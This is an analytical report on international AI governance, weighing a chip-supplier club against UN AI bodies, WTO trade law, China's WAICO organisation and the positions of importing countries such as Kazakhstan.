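The best arrangement would probably leave chip licences to the club and have UN bodies assess the science and hear appeals from states that lose access. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, but no body to hear appeals. The United States opposes giving the UN a larger role. China wants the UN to be the main forum and would almost certainly object to a club that shut it out.

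### Overlapping institutions

Scholars of international institutions call an arrangement like this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single hierarchy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who controls the genes in seeds. The UN's food agency had treated those genes as a common heritage that anyone could use. A biodiversity treaty then gave each state rights over the genes found on its territory, while world trade rules required legal protection for new plant varieties. Nobody had decided which rules took precedence, so governments took their disputes to whichever institution was likely to favour them, and sometimes promoted a rule in one institution to force a change in another.

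A state that lost its chip supply could do the same. It might ask the UN General Assembly to condemn the club, bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and join a Chinese-led organisation, all at the same time.

Robert Keohane and Victor were more hopeful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that governments' interests were too varied for one comprehensive climate treaty, and that a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily. Their tests of a good regime complex include whether its rules fit together, whether the rule-makers answer to the people affected, and whether states can tell what they have to do. A chip club could easily fail the last test. A buyer facing UN guidelines, club standards and American licence conditions would need to know which of them it had to meet to get its chips.

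In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international AI body with many separate ones. A central body would have more political weight, and small states could attend one set of meetings instead of dozens. But it might be slow, and it would have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but that a bad one that governments couldn't later change might be worse than fragmentation. A club with an outer layer tries to avoid the choice between strict rules and wide membership by applying the strict rules only to its core members and letting many other states join the outer layer.

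How well this works depends on how the layers relate. A smaller institution can be nested inside a broader one, which means its rules must follow the broader one's principles. Free-trade areas are nested in the WTO, which allows them only on certain conditions, such as covering substantially all the trade between their members. Other institutions overlap without either being subordinate to the other. Rival institutions compete for the same members, as an American-led club and a Chinese-led organisation might if each barred its members from joining the other.

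### What the UN has set up

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to create two AI bodies as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology policy. The Assembly set out their mandates in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel publishes a yearly report on existing research, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

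The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two chairs write a summary of each meeting. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a data centre, certify a country, impose a penalty or address military AI. Both depend on the UN's existing resources for staff.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Gulf Daily News reported that it was not intended to produce a treaty. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that the panel had warned in June that malicious people using AI, or AI systems acting on their own, could cause a catastrophe. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial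 Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

Guterres went further on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants a global framework for managing AI risks to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't manage all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop it within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that the panel and the Dialogue should be used to build this cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

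A Secretary-General can propose a framework, but only governments can negotiate one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The 2025 resolution requires the chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue. To meet the one-year deadline, governments would have to turn that consultation into a negotiation or start a separate one.

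### Washington, Beijing and the other suppliers

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members of the artificial intelligence panel, whose terms began in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

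The US government has since repeated this position. In June the administration rejected a global framework for governing AI at the second Pax Silica summit, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the meeting that worries about control did not justify a new global governance structure.

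Some cooperation is still possible. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes three parallel efforts: groups of governments with similar views, a limited agreement between Washington and Beijing on incidents involving AI, and work within the UN itself, where the other two might eventually come together.

Other supplier states are friendlier to the UN. South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the panel, as did Australia and Israel, which are also founding signatories of Pax Silica. Germany was among twenty countries that called in September for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The United States did not join them. If the core included both the United States and these countries, its members would disagree about the UN from the start.

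China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 24 November that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology and warned against technological barriers and bloc confrontation, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In September he had criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to choose sides. While supporting the UN, China is also building an institution that it proposed itself, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's Chinese-language report *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) records Fu's invitation to join. He called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

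A club that published its conditions and admitted any state that met them would be less open to Fu's criticism than one that excluded China outright. It would still have to answer the objection from Guterres, who said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", as UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

### How nuclear suppliers formed their links

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors of its own. Its members rely on the IAEA, a larger and near-universal body, to check buyers and supply evidence. Each government then decides whether to grant an export licence. The IAEA also publishes the group's guidelines, although they don't bind the agency.

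In 1992, the nuclear suppliers adopted a rule on inspecting a buyer's whole nuclear programme. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by then most of the world's states, endorsed the rule in 1995 at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. This strengthened the link between the suppliers and the treaty's wider membership, because the suppliers could now point to a rule that their customers had accepted too. The suppliers still made an exception for India in 2008.

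The IAEA also offers a precedent for dealing with Taiwan, which lost China's seat at the UN in 1971 and can't join the agency. Inspectors still visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States. An AI agency with UN ties would need a similar agreement, because Taiwan makes most of the chips and China would oppose giving Taiwan a seat.

Security Council Resolution 1540 made the supplier groups' control lists, drawn up by a few dozen governments, part of an obligation on all UN members. The Council passed it unanimously in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. It requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. The resolution defines those materials partly through "relevant multilateral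 treaties and arrangements", a phrase that covers the supplier groups' lists.

Some governments complained that fifteen Council members were making law for everyone else. China also got the drafters to remove a reference to intercepting shipments. But no permanent member had to give up weapons or accept new inspections, which made agreement much easier. The committee that oversees the resolution can review national laws and arrange help, but it can't punish a state that does too little.

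A Council resolution on AI could oblige every state to keep criminals and terrorists from using advanced models to make weapons. Amodei made a similar suggestion to the Council in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying what models can do. China might vote for such a resolution, though hardly for one that approved an American-led refusal to sell it chips.

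### Four ways to join the layers

Under Belfield's plan, the UN would set the standards and the club would enforce them, although the agency he proposes could start outside the UN. National AI safety institutes would first test models together, AI summits would agree on safeguards, and the agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, wants the General Assembly to begin work on verification and a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. He argues that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and that inspectors need access to places outside the coalition.

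Ryan acknowledges that this is hard. Negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions generally don't bind anyone, so Washington could ignore a standard that more than a hundred countries supported. The process is also slow. The UN's scientific panel produced its first report over 21 months after the UN decided to create it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it fell more than sixfold in that time.

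**The club sets the standards and the UN endorses them.** The nuclear suppliers' inspection rule followed this path, as did the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which the Security Council urged all states to follow in 2005. The club could start without waiting for a UN vote. But China could veto an endorsement in the Security Council, and developing countries could defeat one in the General Assembly. Until the UN endorsed the standards, outsiders would be following rules they had no part in writing.

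In a message to the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a similar arrangement in which access to markets, rather than chips, would depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. According to allAfrica, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. A country or bloc with a large market could enforce such a condition without controlling any step of chip production, but the Paris Call would first need more precise promises.

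**The club would issue licenses, while the UN would supply the science and hear appeals.** The club could base its standards on the UN scientific panel's published reports without anyone's permission. Appeals are harder to arrange because the panel has no authority to judge individual cases. The General Assembly could create an appeals body by majority vote, but the suppliers would have to promise to follow its rulings.

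Powerful states have accepted outside review of a blacklist before. After European courts objected that people on the Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list had no fair way to challenge their listing, the Council created an independent ombudsperson in 2009. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member sends the case to the full Council. The Council kept the power to make the final decision, which probably made the system easier for its permanent members to accept. A chip club could begin with a similar compromise between independent review and control by its members.

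**The club and the UN stay separate.** This arrangement needs no agreement, and it is roughly how Pax Silica and the UN's AI bodies operate now. The club could act quickly, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its evidence. Companies might face conflicting standards, and countries that disliked the club's rules could look for support in Shanghai.

| Arrangement | Who could block it | Gain in legitimacy | Cost in speed |
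|---|---|---|---|
| UN sets standards, club enforces | Supplier states, or any permanent member if the Security Council decides | Large, because all states can take part | Years before the first rule |
| Club sets standards, UN endorses | China in the Security Council, or a majority in the General Assembly | Moderate, but only after endorsement | Little, since the club can start first |
| UN supplies science and appeals, club licenses | The United States, by refusing to accept rulings | Moderate, because outsiders get a hearing | Weeks or months for each appeal |
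| Separate bodies | Nobody | Little | None |

The most promising arrangement seems to be for the UN to provide the science and hear appeals, because appeals, the slowest step, would come after an urgent decision had already taken effect. This would also let supplier states other than the United States support the UN without giving it control of their exports. The United States would still have to accept that an outside body could judge it to be wrong.

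### A suspected training run

Suppose the club requires an independent assessment before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A whistleblower reports that a developer in a member country is secretly training a larger model on 20,000 H100s. At the rough speed used earlier, those chips could reach the threshold in about 60 days. The case might go as follows, with deadlines chosen only for illustration:

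1. **Accusation, day 1.** The club sends the evidence to the country's government and gives it ten days to reply. The government can end the case by producing the missing assessment.
2. **Review, days 11 to 30.** Independent experts compare the claim with power use, the chip registry and the cloud company's records. The government refuses to admit inspectors, and the experts report that the suspicion is reasonable.
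3. **Suspension, day 31.** The suppliers stop new shipments for 90 days. Under the voting rule suggested earlier, any exception would need four votes out of five.
4. **Appeal, days 32 to 75.** The country appeals to a UN-linked panel and now lets inspectors in. They confirm that weather forecasting took up 12 million of the 28.8 million chip-hours available over 60 days, which left too few for this site to have finished the alleged run.
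5. **Return, day 90.** The appeal panel recommends ending the suspension. Shipments resume after 15 days unless the suppliers unanimously reject the recommendation.

If the inspectors had confirmed the run, the country could have regained access by having the model tested and closing the gap in its own supervision. Either way, it would have known in advance what it had to do.

Under this timetable, a run that began on day 1 would be half finished before the suspension started. In an emergency, the club would therefore have to cut off rented computing first and hold the review and appeal afterwards.

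Secret evidence would cause trouble too. An intelligence service might know about the run from an intercepted message but refuse to show the message to foreign reviewers. The club could let a few experts with security clearance see such material, but the accused state might not trust them. It would be safer to use intelligence only to decide where to send inspectors, and to base the suspension on what they found or on a refusal to let them in.

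The accused government could also say that the data centre was military. The present UN bodies couldn't then consider the matter, so an appeals panel would need a wider mandate than theirs. Even if the country won its appeal, the US Commerce Department could keep refusing to issue an export licence unless Congress passed a law requiring it to follow the panel's ruling.

### World trade law

If the club's states supplied chips to some WTO members but refused them to others, they would break two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, unless an exception applied. Article I requires a member that gives one country a trade advantage, on exports or imports, to give the same advantage to all other members. Article XI bans most export restrictions other than taxes, including those that work through licences.

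Keeping the club informal wouldn't solve this. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for pressing its chipmakers not to export below certain prices, even though the pressure wasn't legally binding. Several supplier states have themselves relied on the same rules, as when the United States, the EU and Japan won a case in 2014 against China's export quotas on rare earths.

The general exceptions in Article XX offer one defence. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, argue that a climate club could rely on the exceptions for protecting life or health and for conserving exhaustible natural resources, though they accept that this raises unsettled legal questions. The conservation exception wouldn't help a chip club, which would have to show that its restrictions were necessary to protect human life. An excluded country could reply that monitored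 cloud access would protect people just as well while restricting trade less. The club would then have to prove that the monitoring wasn't good enough.

Article XX also forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the United States had broken this rule in applying its ban on shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles as it required. The judges accepted the ban's aim, but the United States had demanded essentially the same methods that American boats used, and had given countries no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that worked equally well, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001. A chip club would have a stronger case if it accepted different national safety laws that achieved similar results and offered the sort of appeal described above.

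Governments could instead use the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that panels could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

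The security argument is easier to make for chips that might help a rival's armed forces than for chips sold to a friendly country with weak AI laws. A separate part of Article XXI covers actions a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council ordered states to withhold chips from a country, suppliers could obey without breaking trade law. Any of the five permanent members, including China, could veto such an order, so it could protect the club in a dispute with a small importer but not with China.

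The legal risk differs between suppliers. A country that brings a case against the United States may get no final ruling, because the WTO still has no appeal judges. But the EU, Japan and China have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against Dutch or Japanese restrictions without getting one against identical American restrictions. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and Washington replied that the organisation was the wrong place to discuss national security.

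Nordhaus would amend trade law to allow his climate club, but Mavroidis and Tarr point out that the WTO's two successful amendments took about twenty years to become law. A waiver, which suspends particular rules for a particular purpose, can be much faster. The Kimberley Process, which aims to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, allows its members to trade rough diamonds only with one another. The UN General Assembly supported the idea in 2000, the scheme began in January 2003, and the WTO granted a waiver that May. The scheme is the closest precedent for a chip club with both UN backing and a secure place in trade law. But WTO members normally grant waivers by consensus, so China could refuse to approve one for a club that excluded it.

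## Is the club fair to the states left outside, and how do they respond?

A chip club could be fair to importing countries if they helped write its rules and could afford to follow them, but its advocates haven't worked out how those countries would vote. No such club exists, so the best evidence of how outsiders would respond is how they have responded to American chip policy. Some have accepted American terms. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese group, while 37 other countries, including China, have joined only the Chinese one.

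### The case against a closed club

Ryan makes two main objections to Amodei's coalition of democracies, and both apply to most closed clubs. Inspectors can't look for dangerous projects outside the club, and outsiders have no part in writing its rules. He adds that the countries with the least say may be among the most exposed, because an engineered virus would do great harm where hospitals have little spare capacity, as would a cyberattack where power grids are poorly defended. He wants the most exposed states at the centre of setting standards for testing and reporting. He also thinks exclusion would weaken the democracies' claim to make the rules, because that claim rests on letting others take part.

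Belfield expects critics to compare the club to the nuclear order, with its permanent haves and have-nots. The comparison is too harsh in one way, because a chip club could apply the same rules to everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967. But under that treaty the nuclear powers promised the have-nots in return that they would negotiate disarmament, though they have done little about it since. Of the five designs, only MIRI's treaty would make the leading AI states stop. Under the others, an American company that passed its tests could train a larger model, while most countries would have the same permission but lack the means to use it.

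Gomes cites a count of the world's public cloud regions, the areas where companies rent out data-centre capacity. Only 30 countries had regions offering AI chips. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. Gomes doubts that falling prices will solve this. A country that rents a cheap foreign model still sends its data abroad and can't train a model of its own.

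Inspections raise a question of sovereignty. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis of the worldwide chip rule that Washington drafted and then withdrew, argues that American officials could have claimed a right to enter foreign data centres and read their logs, giving Washington increasing control over buildings on other countries' soil. A Chinese university has reasons to put this strongly, but the paper also quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, who worried that Washington wanted to use such broad licensing as leverage over allies. A safety club would also need inspections, which governments might accept more readily from an international agency than from the US Commerce Department.

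The fear of dependence became more concrete in mid-2026, when the United States briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Other countries reacted badly enough that Marco Rubio told American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" (The Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*). Washington may have had a good safety reason, but a foreign hospital or bank that relied on one of the models would have had no say in the decision.

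### What the advocates can answer

O'Keefe and Belfield reply that states could join by meeting the club's conditions, an option that doesn't exist under the present controls. This reply is weaker for Amodei's coalition, which would begin with democracies, and it would do little to reassure a government that doubts the suppliers would keep their word.

Advocates can also point out that universal talks have produced no binding limits on AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that the UN's current initiatives can't lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty. The framework Guterres has since called for is still a proposal. If frontier AI is as dangerous as the advocates believe, waiting for every country to agree could be the least fair choice, because the countries Ryan worries about would suffer most from an accident.

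This is a good reason to start with a few states, but not to deny importers a vote later. Under the Montreal Protocol's original text, a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits only if it represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. That favoured the rich countries, which consumed the most. A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption requirement with one for majorities among both developing and developed members, so neither group could impose tighter limits on the other.

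### What would make membership open in practice

The club could copy the Montreal voting rule for its safety standards, with supplier states in one group and importers in the other. Suppliers would still issue the licences, so they could act quickly in an emergency, but they couldn't make the standards stricter for everyone else unless most importers agreed.

A government also needs to be able to tell whether it qualifies. It can check whether it meets a rule requiring an independent test before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it is a "trusted partner", the term in the Pax Silica Declaration. A refused country would need written reasons and the kind of UN-linked appeal described earlier. The club could also publish the share of each country's chip orders it approves. If it approved 95% of orders from allies and 40% from other certified countries, outsiders would have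 evidence of bias to bring to the appeal.

Compliance costs would fall hardest on small buyers. Suppose every member needs 20 specialists to inspect data centres and check reports, at a total cost of $3 million a year. That is 0.06% of chip spending for a country that buys $5 billion worth, but 6% for one that buys $50 million worth. If five small buyers shared one team, each would pay about 1.2%.

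The regional certifying bodies that Gomes proposes could provide such teams, and O'Keefe's benefit-sharing could help pay for them. Neighbours might be lenient with one another, so the club would have to audit the certifiers. The club could accept their certificates unless it objected publicly within, say, 30 days.

### China's rival organisation

China's premier proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in July 2025. It can't have been a response to Pax Silica, which began five months later, though the American chip controls were already nearly three years old. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

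SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European standards project in China, lists the 37 states that had joined WAICO by August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Vietnam and Iran. Apart from China, no member controls a chokepoint in making advanced AI chips. But the members Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the five countries that the American rule of November 2026 singled out for chip licences, so WAICO includes some of the importers a club would most want to recruit.

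Magliveras sets out the founding terms:

- **Entry.** Any state may apply. The agreement sets no criteria, but the organisation's council must approve each application.
- **Decisions.** Two-thirds of the members must attend. They decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the votes cast.
- **Money.** Members pay dues scaled to their contribution class in the Universal Postal Union. The council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals.
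- **Start and exit.** The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. A member can leave with a year's notice.

The voting rules would let the other members outvote China. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 will make a quorum and as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. But China hosts the organisation and has most of the technology that the others hope to get from it. Its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, before any other member did.

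WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training officials, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, supporting open-source development and bringing national rules and standards closer together. They do not include inspecting data centres or penalising members. An organisation can easily admit every state if it doesn't require any of them to restrain a developer.

Its appeal rests partly on fairness. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, a Chinese government transcript, Guo argues that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. An Asian diplomat quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

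Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly collects projects China was already running with individual countries. She also thinks Washington's policy changes, including the brief curbs on Anthropic's models, might make China look like the steadier partner.

Chinese state media present American-led groups as the opposite of this openness. Ten days after ten governments signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* called them an "exclusive small circle" blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration bans no trade, so "blockading" fits the separate American export controls better. The newspaper's other complaint, that a few countries can't define AI governance for all of humanity,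 is close to Ryan's.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry too.

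The country's chips come from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200s, and it had to wait for an American export licence before it could start the first. It now plans a $10 billion data-centre complex with 100,000 Nvidia chips, including the GB300. At the ratio used in the earlier G42 example, replacing 100,000 GB300s would take almost 700,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or nearly half of Huawei's expected output for 2026. China supplies other parts of the country's AI industry, but for now it could hardly replace the American chips.

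The double membership alarmed Washington. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, to the 35 signatories of June's statement on AI opportunity. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but doesn't name China. It is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first.

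The threat has some force because Kazakhstan needs American licences. But Pax Silica membership doesn't guarantee anyone chips, and the United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals, so each country has something to lose. A safety club would not need to bar members from WAICO. Kazakhstan could belong to WAICO and still report its training runs and admit inspectors, and if the club forced Kazakhstan out, it would lose a member that can speak to both sides.

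### Joining, and objecting from within

India, Qatar and the UAE all accepted the American offer to join Pax Silica within months of its launch. India and the UAE have not joined WAICO, although Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran and Ethiopia, their fellow members of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, all signed China's agreement.

Fudan University reports that, to get chips, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. This is good evidence that a government will change its conduct for chips, although none of those changes was about AI safety. Few importers could make a similar offer. A safety club would be fairer to poor countries in this respect, because it would ask for tests and inspections instead of investment.

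A government can also join an American-led group without persuading its own public. The Philippines has agreed to develop an industrial hub under Pax Silica in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against the hub, fearing that it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. By official estimates, the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 450,000 people at 200 litres each.

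Richer countries also face local opposition to data centres, and San Francisco and Oakland both paused new ones in October. But the protests are a warning for any club that plans to reward members with computing infrastructure, because a new data centre is a poor reward for the people who lose their land or water to it. This supports O'Keefe's view that recipients should choose the benefits themselves.

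### Building a frontier model together

Some middle powers may not want to depend on either Washington or Beijing. In an Oxford memo of November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers, but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. According to the memo, they can either adopt American or Chinese models, in which case the supplier can withdraw access or demand worse terms, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily.

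The memo compares four ways out:

| Option | Distance from the frontier | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | A foreign company or government can cut off access |
| Use open-weight models | More than six months behind | Developers may stop releasing the strongest ones |
| Support a national company | Behind | Each country pays for the same work |
| Build a model together | At or near the frontier, if it works | Needs pooled money and American chips |

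Abecassis and colleagues favour the last option, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They project that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. Researchers would work together at a few core sites, and members would share the costs and the right to use the results.

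The computing power is within reach. The memo relies on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips were Nvidia's B300s, they would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly one and a half times that of the world's largest data centre today. The estimate of available talent is less convincing. The memo finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who moved to American companies years ago and may not want to return.

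The bigger problem is that, according to the memo's own notes, access to computing power means, in practice, access to American chips. Washington could therefore slow the project by withholding export licences. It might hesitate, because likely partners such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control chokepoints of their own.

Pooling could help a safety club if the joint developer accepted the club's rules and showed that a company could follow them and still compete. According to the memo, responsible development could attract researchers, and there is a market for reliable AI that existing companies don't serve. But the project would also add another developer to the race, under pressure from governments that had spent billions to catch up.

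### Compliance, hedging or a second bloc

Exclusion has produced all three responses, and a country's choice seems to depend mostly on what it has to offer. Rich or strategically important importers such as the UAE and India accepted American offers. Kazakhstan has minerals that Washington wants, which let it join both sides. Many WAICO members had no comparable offer, so they gave up little by joining.

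WAICO isn't yet a second chip bloc, because China can't supply its members with enough advanced chips. That could change in the 2030s, and China could then compete for importers by asking less of them. In the earlier example, a small importer gained 80 by joining the club, after subtracting 20 for the burden of following its rules. If Chinese chips were worth 60 to it and came with another 25 in aid and no safety rules, it would gain 85 and do better outside the club. The club would have to reduce the burden of its rules below 15 or offer more itself. Both blocs could end up weakening their standards to keep their members.

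Weaker standards could also spread without any formal decision. Blablová expects rules and habits to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to push into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Governments in rival blocs would probably also share less information about accidents, and inspectors from one bloc would have little chance of entering the other's data centres.

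A Chinese-led group could also do some good. Blablová points out that if WAICO promoted serious safety testing, it could improve models that people use worldwide, including in countries that no American-led club would reach. WAICO's agreement already lists addressing AI risks among its purposes. The two groups could begin by recognising each other's test results, which would require common methods but no chip sales. This is more likely if countries such as Kazakhstan can belong to both.
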